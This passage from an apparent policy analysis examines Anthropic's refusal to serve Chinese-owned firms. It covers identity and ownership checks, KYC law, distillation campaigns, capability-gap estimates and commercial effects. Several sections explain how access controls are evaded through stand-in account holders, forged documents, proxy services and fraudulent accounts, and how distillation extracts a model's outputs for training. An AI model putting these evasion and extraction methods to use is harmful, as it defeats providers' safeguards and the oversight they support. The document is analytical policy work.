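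Sellers of accounts adapted. In November, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) described a trade in forged documents and in the services of people who hold accounts for others. This suggests that the checks have some effect, since nobody would pay a stand-in if an invented name still worked. The checks probably make evasion more expensive and less reliable, which matters more to a student than to a company with a multibillion-dollar technology budget.

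A stand-in also defeats document checks. The passport and selfie are genuine and match, but someone else uses the account. To notice this, Anthropic has to monitor activity after the check.

Customer checks seem to be keeping excluded firms out. In November, EconoTimes collected reports from users who had passed a check with a Chinese passport and later lost access. One said they passed on October 31, faced a second review on November 12, the day the new regional policy took effect, and then had their account closed by Anthropic. Others said they could still use Claude after checks involving Chinese passports. By November 12, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed as a result, so these reports can't show what share of excluded users it caught.

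Anthropic also tried a hidden check. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* reports that an April 2026 release of Claude Code contained code intended to identify Chinese users. After users discovered it, Anthropic said it was meant to guard against distillation and announced that it would remove the code. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that Alibaba then told its employees to stop using Claude Code and delete all Claude models. So the check drove out an excluded company by making it distrust the software. Lawful customers had the same reason for distrust, because they used the same tool.

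### What an accurate check gets wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 business accounts, of which 5,000 belong to excluded firms. Its check catches 90% of those 5,000 accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excluded firms | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Lawful firms | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

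Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags, or 31%, are right, so a flagged firm is more than twice as likely to be lawful as excluded. Lawful firms outnumber excluded ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If only 1,000 of the accounts belonged to excluded firms, about 8% of the same check's flags would be right.

Reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags much more than catching more evaders does. If the check wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful firms instead of 1%, there would be 995 false flags and 82% of all flags would be correct. If it caught every excluded firm but still flagged 1% of lawful firms, only 33% of flags would be correct. Anthropic has reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for a system that detects distillation, according to *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans (袁, 2026). But that system analyzes what customers ask the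 model to do. An ownership check relies on records that are often missing or out of date, so it is unlikely to be as accurate.

Having a person review each flag would reduce wrongful closures. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of the lawful firms but also mistakenly clear 10% of the excluded ones. The developer would then close 4,050 accounts correctly and 995 wrongly, so 80% of closures would be right. However, 950 excluded firms would keep their access instead of 500. At an hour per review, 14,450 reviews would occupy about eight full-time employees for a year. A company with Anthropic's revenue can easily afford that, so cost does not justify closing business accounts on an automatic flag alone.

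The 90% catch rate also combines firms that disclose their owners with firms that hide them. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 excluded firms give their real names and owners, and the check catches all of them. The other 1,000 hide their ownership, and the check catches half. The overall catch rate is still 90%, but all 500 firms that get through set out to deceive the seller. A defence supplier is more likely to hide its ownership than a games studio is. The check could therefore keep out most of the excluded firms and still let in many of the dangerous ones.

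Ownership changes, so a developer has to check each customer more than once. If it ran the check four times a year and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 39,000 lawful firms at least once. In practice, the check would tend to flag the same firms each time, because a complicated but lawful ownership structure would keep causing the same error. Fewer firms would then be wrongly flagged, but those firms would have to prove repeatedly that they are lawful.

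### Lawful customers who fail the check

The clearest reports of harm concern Russians. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude for work. New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, but Anthropic blocked his account as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

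As Meduza points out, Anthropic's policy on supported regions doesn't mention nationality or citizenship, so a Russian in New Zealand should qualify. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints. It may have had other evidence about some of these users. In a letter to one user in Georgia, its security team referred to a "large number of signals" associated with his account but didn't tell him what he had done wrong, which made it hard for him to correct a mistake.

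Chinese citizens abroad face the same risk. Chinese citizenship doesn't exclude an engineer who lives in Singapore and works for a locally owned company, but a Chinese passport is the document she is most likely to have. If Anthropic treats it as strong evidence that she lives in China, she will need to prove otherwise, for example with a residence permit. Her company could also suffer if she completes its business check, because her passport becomes part of the application even though her citizenship doesn't affect who owns the company.

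These reports can't show how common such mistakes are. People who lose an account are more likely to write about it online than people who pass the check without trouble. Some people may also claim to live abroad when they don't. But users who moved to a competitor without complaining wouldn't appear in the reports.

Appeal figures don't settle the question either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. The figures cover every kind of violation and aren't broken down by region or customer type.

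A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original ban was wrong. 袁 describes users in mainland China who recovered accounts using appeal letters that circulated online. The same article describes a mainland user who had hidden his location for over a year before Anthropic banned him on the grounds that he was under 18. Another took no precautions and still had three working accounts. Such uneven enforcement gives lawful customers little guidance on how to avoid being banned.

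A wrongful ban can stop a small developer's whole business. Suppose a Singapore start-up sells accounting software that depends on Claude. If Anthropic closes its account and restores it two weeks later, the start-up may have lost several customers. A large bank would probably have a second supplier and a contact at Anthropic to call. The start-up could also arrange a second supplier, but it would have to test its product on both models.

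Small developers must also do some of the checking, since Anthropic's terms make them responsible for their own users. A start-up that spends half an hour checking each of its 400 business customers needs 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. If 0.5% of its customers are excluded firms, as in the larger example, two of the 400 are. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that restrictions can fail to stop determined users while harming legitimate developers and researchers. That is a danger here, but better reviews and a faster appeal process would reduce it without ending the exclusion.

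### Customer checks in law

The Commerce Department proposed the most ambitious KYC duty in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing power over the internet would have had to identify their foreign customers, verify the information and keep records. If a customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. Providers would have had to make sure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and stop working with those that didn't.

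Each provider would have had to certify its checks to the department every year and report any dealings with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Violations would have carried the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which include up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful offences.

The proposal was still not final when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump immediately revoked the 2023 executive order behind the duty to report AI training. The duty to identify customers rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation didn't remove its legal basis.

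Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have restricted less than an ownership rule. A cloud provider that served Ant's Singapore entity would have had to ask about its owners, but could generally have kept it as a customer. The department would have had to take a further step to prohibit or restrict accounts from particular countries or people. The proposal covered services on which customers run software of their own choosing, so a developer that only sells answers from its own model probably fell outside it.

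The chip rule of January 2026 contains know-your-customer (KYC) conditions that did take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters seek licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and Macau. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such licences. It now considers them case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications, and otherwise still presumes refusal.

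The exporter must send BIS a description of the receiving company's KYC procedures, which must keep out military users, companies on certain restricted lists and some others. If the receiving company rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the company won't transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS also receives the list of remote users from China and seven other places.

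These checks have a different purpose from Anthropic's. Most remote users of a data centre in China will be Chinese, and the rule allows that, so Chinese ownership alone doesn't disqualify a user. The rule also relies heavily on the receiving company, which must investigate its own paying customers. An American exporter has limited ways to check the answers from abroad. BIS plans to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

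BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That can't leave much time to find out who owns the remote users. The rule sets no penalty of its own. An exporter that fails to provide the certifications will probably not get the licence, while one that lies to BIS faces the ordinary penalties for breaking export rules.

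| Rule | Who checks whom | What the government receives | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Anthropic checks its customers, who are responsible for their own users | The terms set no regular reporting duty | Loss of the account |
| Cloud proposal of January 2024, not final when Biden left office | Cloud providers and their foreign resellers check foreign customers and their owners | Yearly certifications and reports on certain AI training | Civil and criminal penalties |
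| Chip rule of January 2026 | The company receiving the chips checks its remote users, and the exporter passes on the information | A description of the checks and a list of certain remote users | Probable refusal of the licence, or export penalties for false statements |

Sellers of model access had no comparable general duty to check who owns their customers when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company listed the risk that new laws or executive orders might stop it from serving customers associated with China, or require it to add technical controls on access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against distillation, but that bill targets the copying of models, a narrower problem than deciding which firms may buy access.

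Anthropic already has a legal reason to check some of its business partners. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of certain sensitive data to suppliers, employees and investors with particular ties to China. According to Zhou, Anthropic may have to review and renegotiate contracts to comply. That could give it some experience of tracing ownership, though it would be checking far fewer companies than it has customers.

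A legal duty on model sellers would also change how they treat doubtful cases. Suppose a lawful customer brings in $5,000 of profit a year, and serving an excluded firm leads to a civil penalty of $374,474, the maximum fixed amount under the export rules in 2025. A seller that cared only about money would refuse any customer with more than about a 1.3% chance of being excluded. If the government penalised only one violation in ten, that threshold would rise to about 12%. In the screening example, a flagged firm has a 31% chance of being excluded, so the seller would close its account unless a review cleared it.

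Banks have responded to money-laundering rules by dropping whole groups of customers who are expensive to check. If AI sellers did the same, they would probably drop small firms with Chinese founders, Cayman parents or incomplete records, including many that the law isn't meant to exclude. Congress could limit this by protecting sellers that do a specified check in good faith, even if an excluded firm gets through.

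## Whether lost access slows Chinese AI development

Even a perfect customer check would slow Chinese AI development only if the firms it kept out had no good replacement for the American models they lost. How good a replacement they could find depends on whether they used those models to run their products, write code or train rival models.

### What excluded firms can use instead

A Shenzhen-owned company in Singapore that runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude should be able to replace Claude fairly easily. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Others had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

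The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared what pairs of models cost to run on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. The chatbot company might lose some quality by switching, but this would hardly affect Chinese AI research.

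Engineers at a Chinese AI developer have more to lose, because the code they write goes into the next model. They can still switch to other coding tools, as the Beijing founder did when he replaced Claude Code with Codex in a weekend. Chinese models have also become serious alternatives. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task on its own.

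How much losing Claude slows an AI developer depends on how much worse the substitute is. Suppose a research project takes 100 days without a coding model, 40 of them spent on coding. If Claude doubles coding speed, the project takes 80 days. If the best substitute makes coding 1.7 times as fast, it takes about 83.5 days, so losing Claude delays the project by about 4%. Losing all coding models would delay it by 25%. These numbers are invented, but exclusion by one company probably causes a delay closer to the smaller figure.

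Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has shown that its own model can do some of this work. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes how Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, which turns code into instructions for AI chips. The compiler matched or beat two standard ones in Moonshot's tests, but Clark notes that Moonshot didn't mention using it in production.

Among the uses of American models, US officials worry most about developers training rival models on the outputs. A developer that can no longer train on Claude's outputs can collect answers from GPT or Gemini, use a strong open-weight model, or spend more on its own training methods.

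### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer first chooses a skill, such as fixing bugs in Python programs. It writes thousands of prompts that call for this skill, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), and saves the answers. It then checks the answers, for example by running the code, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

The student learns by predicting the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

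L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. Training on many examples also makes the student better at similar questions that the teacher never answered.

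AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic process in which they used GPT models to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

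The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a developer has its model attempt a task many times, then trains it to make the highly graded attempts more likely. The student writes the attempts itself, so it isn't limited to imitating Claude's answers, although it may also learn to give bad answers that Claude mistakenly grades highly.

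DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Cheung writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, that step-by-step reasoning is the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American developers lead most clearly.

Distillation has limits. The student receives the teacher's answers but not its weights, training software or computing power. It learns little about subjects the prompts didn't cover, and a small student may be unable to match a large teacher however many examples it is trained on. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. That wait may be short, since when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax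 redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Academics commonly distill commercial models for research, as Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee.

### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June 10 letter to Congress, it made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report, places the alleged campaign between April 22 and June 5. ICTbusiness' *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Gaining Illicit Access to Claude* lists the skills the campaign targeted.

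| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

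The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer gained. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the four, still had about 14 times as many exchanges as the Shanghai researchers' whole training set had examples.

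Anthropic based its attribution of the February campaigns on internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accused. But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also blamed Chinese firms for large-scale distillation, and Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both documented campaigns like those against Claude.

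A joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on industrial-scale distillation went further in September 2026, naming StepFun and Z.ai as well as the four firms in the table. The agencies say that the six firms extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese regulators were milder in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

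Chinese military researchers have also trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This supports Chhabra's worry about who benefits from access.

It gives much less support to an ownership test, however. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba are headquartered in China, so the older location test already barred them from using Claude there. The ownership rule extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries, which closed a legitimate route to Claude. But Anthropic says the developers bought access from proxy services that used false accounts, and neither test stops that by itself.

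### How much distillation adds

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American security agencies side with the official, describing distillation as the core of the six firms' strategy. They write that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure for either.

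Chan's view is closer to that of the Chinese insiders. He argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Outsiders can check this published research more easily than claims about secret training data, but they can't tell from it how much of a model's ability came from distillation and how much from the developers' own innovations.

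The Trump administration claims that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. *America First*, a commentary on K3's release, says the model "is definitely borrowing something from US models", but adds that Chinese laboratories have also pioneered techniques that American ones now use, and that it is unclear how anyone could quantify the two contributions.

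Distillation could matter without accounting for most of a model's training. As a rough illustration, if each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case yielded 1,000 usable tokens, the total would be 28.8 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so these answers would make up a tiny share of the text. They would be useful mainly in the later stages of training, after the model has acquired broad knowledge, when the developer trains it to reason or use tools.

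At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the same answers would cost about $576,000. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, they would cost less than $6 million. A large AI developer can afford that many times over, so Anthropic has to make the answers hard to collect in bulk. If Anthropic blocked half of them, the developer might just collect for twice as long.

### Kimi K3 and the capability gap

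Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the most careful comparison of the model with American ones, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only hacking and uses two tests.

The first was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, with partial credit for progress. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. On average, those models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it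 for none.

In the other test, the institutes had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven.

Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so K3 could be somewhat better than its result. The network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone.

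The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but an ordinary customer of the American models would get much less help with hacking. The American safeguards may also partly explain K3's low score. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the gap, and a developer who trains on the answers of a model with safeguards plausibly sees few working attacks to learn from.

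K3 looks much closer to the frontier on general tests. Clark writes that it typically matches or trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual benchmarks, but he finds it brittle in ways that suggest Moonshot tuned it to those tests. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an interest in the answer, but the exploit results fit his view.

Estimates of the gap vary with the method:

| Estimate | Date | Gap |
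|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, performance | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year |
| UK AISI, hacking, open-weight models only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| China Daily, performance | October 2026 | About 3% |

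Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach levels American models have already reached. UK AISI used a similar method with 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, or assuming that open-weight models will match the large jump that the best closed models made in April 2026. The lowest figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

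A gap measured as a percentage is harder to interpret than one measured in months. If an American model scores 80 on a test and a Chinese model scores 72, the gap is 10%. If their successors score 95 and 90, the gap is about 5%, even though the Chinese model now makes twice as many mistakes as the American one, up from 1.4 times as many. The percentage can shrink simply because the test has become too easy for both.

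The estimates in months are therefore the better guide. They suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly half a year behind by mid-2026, close to the six-to-nine-month lead that Chhabra claimed in July.

### Access compared with computing power

Chinese developers have stayed that close with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with less computing power can partly compensate with more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation.

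The size of one of China's largest AI data centres gives an idea of the constraint on computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site cost about $6.4 billion. It had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028.

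Chip exports can add far more computing power than a site of that size. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those chips would equal roughly 37 sites the size of Horinger.

China can't quickly make up the shortfall itself, partly because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Together, these advantages give Nvidia a little over 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.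 Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, so Huawei's output is only part of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that these developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

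Access to American models can offset part of a chip shortage. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query, because a Chinese team can keep an American model's solution to a hard problem and use it for training. But the team still needs chips to train its own model and to run it for customers. Anthropic similarly argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

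Computing power therefore probably matters more than access to Claude. A developer with plenty of chips could generate its own training material without Claude, but no amount of access would let a developer train a model without chips. Most Chinese developers have some chips but not enough, so the remaining question is how much access adds for them.

There is little direct evidence on how losing American models affects AI development in Russia, Iran and North Korea. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat the United States and China as the only countries that produce frontier models, and report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. In the other three countries, exclusion probably affects what people can do with AI more than it affects AI development, and they can download Chinese open-weight models instead.

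### Why the gap can't settle the question

The gap between Chinese and American models roughly halved, by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, in the year Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. Neither a narrowing nor a widening gap can show whether the rule slowed Chinese developers, because neither shows what they would have achieved with access. A critic could take the narrowing as proof that exclusion failed or even spurred them on, while a supporter could reply that the gap would have closed completely without the rule.

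tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They include in the American part smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, staff who return from the United States, and the help that researchers get from American models. Refusing customers bears directly on distillation and on that help. It does nothing about smuggled chips or returning staff, so even a firm estimate of the whole American part would overstate what exclusion could remove.

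A controlled experiment could measure how much training on Claude's answers improves another model. Researchers would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and computing power, one on Claude's answers and the other on answers from the best model an excluded developer could still use, such as K3. The difference between the two copies' performance on a given skill would be the value of access to Claude for that skill. Comparing the Claude-trained copy with an untrained one would exaggerate that value, because a developer that loses Claude doesn't stop training.

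Researchers could measure the effect on real developers by comparing their progress before and after the dates on which Anthropic closed groups of accounts. Suppose that developers who lost access had been gaining 10 points every six months on a coding test, then gained only 6 in the next six months. Suppose also that similar Chinese developers who had never used Claude gained 10 points and then 9 over the same periods. Their 1-point slowdown would presumably have other causes, such as a harder test or a shortage of chips. Subtracting it from the first group's 4-point slowdown would leave 3 points attributable to the loss of Claude.

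To measure whether lost access slows Chinese developers, researchers would need Anthropic's records of which developers lost access and when. The developers would have to be similar enough that chip supplies affected them equally. Researchers would also need to know which developers had switched to GPT or Gemini. If most had switched, a small effect would mean only that one company's refusal achieves little, and a ban by every American seller might still slow them down.

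## Which developers lose and gain customers

The commercial effects of exclusion are easier to track than its effects on Chinese research, because Anthropic estimated its lost sales when it announced the ownership rule and showed investors its accounts a year later.

### What the rule cost Anthropic

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the company also expected some of that business to go to rivals. Anthropic does not seem to have updated its estimate since.

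Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales up a recent stretch of sales to a full year, rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the investor site inter.capital. At a steady growth rate, it would have been about $4.3 billion in early September 2025. If the executive meant a yearly loss of $100 million to $300 million, Anthropic gave up between 2% and 7% of its sales.

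Comparing the loss with Anthropic's 2026 revenue understates the rule's cost, because the refused customers would probably have bought more that year. Even a $300 million loss is less than 1% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. But in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Willison (2026) relays a Financial Times report that annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, about 15 times the September estimate. If the refused customers' spending had grown as fast, they would have been paying $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year by then.

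They might have grown more slowly, since cheap Chinese models kept improving, or they might have grown faster. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and processes invoices, publishes data on what its customers spend on AI. Its economist Kharazian (2026) finds in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. A Chinese technology group with thousands of engineers abroad could well have become a customer of that size, so the true loss depends heavily on what a few companies would have done.

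The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11%. At that margin, $300 million of sales yields $33 million of profit. An extra customer probably adds profit at a higher rate, because research costs don't rise with each sale. But Anthropic can use the freed servers for other customers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, so losing Chinese-owned customers is unlikely to have left many servers idle.

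Anthropic also seems to have kept some sales to excluded firms after it barred them in September 2025. Customers it found breaking any of its rules still brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and excluded firms were presumably among them. Anthropic may therefore have started to lose some of these sales only when it expanded its detection systems in August 2026. If so, the rule costs Anthropic more revenue as enforcement improves.

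Anthropic described China mainly as a source of risk in its stock market prospectus, the S-1 filing of October 26, 2026. According to Zhou, it warned that Beijing might respond to American restrictions by limiting American models, and that rivals in less regulated places might move faster. It also warned that failing to keep foreign state actors out, or seeming to fail, could lead to regulatory action and lost business. Anthropic disclosed that its compliance measures haven't always worked and that outsiders have got around its controls. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk isn't necessarily likely.

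Anthropic told investors that a legal ban on serving customers associated with China could shrink its market, even though Chhabra had asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese-headquartered companies' access across the whole sector. A law could exclude more customers than Anthropic's own rule does. It might cover a Singapore firm with a 30% Chinese shareholder, or an American firm that does most of its business in China, and Anthropic can still sell to both.

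Outside shareholders will find it hard to make Anthropic win back the customers it refused. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The co-founders' joint company receives 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board.

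### Where the refused customers went

There seems to be no public count of where refused customers went, and the known cases vary. ByteDance reportedly replaced Claude with Chinese models on its own infrastructure, while its engineers claimed personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. Ant kept using Claude through its Singapore entity, and the Beijing founder who lost Claude Code switched to OpenAI's Codex.

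ByteDance's case suggests that a company may split its spending after a developer refuses to serve it. The company wants a model for its products that the supplier can't cut off, such as an open-weight Chinese one, while its programmers want the best coding tool they can get.

Most of the money is in coding. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to Kharazian. If Chinese-owned firms outside China spend similarly, OpenAI should have gained the most from Anthropic's rule, because it sells a strong coding tool and its published rules allow a Chinese-owned company in Singapore to be a customer. Switching is fairly easy. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that American firms in Ramp's data readily change models for better performance, lower prices or different data requirements,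 and a firm that has lost its account has an even stronger reason to switch.

This can't be confirmed from OpenAI's accounts. Its annualised revenue grew 35% between the start of July and late August 2026, to over $40 billion, but the Financial Times article that Willison quotes attributes the growth to the launch of GPT-5.6. Even if OpenAI had gained $300 million a year from customers Anthropic refused, that would be less than 1% of its revenue, too little to detect in the total.

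The same customers would bring a Chinese developer much less than they paid Anthropic, because Chinese models are cheaper. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparisons on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. At those rates, work that earned Anthropic $200 million a year would earn Z.ai about $80 million or DeepSeek about $4 million. The developers would earn nothing from customers who downloaded the weights and ran the models themselves. These figures are rough, because cybersecurity tasks may not be typical and customers tend to use more of a cheaper model.

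### American companies that chose Chinese models

Chinese models have also won customers that no American developer refuses. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two committees requested documents and briefings over seven months from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

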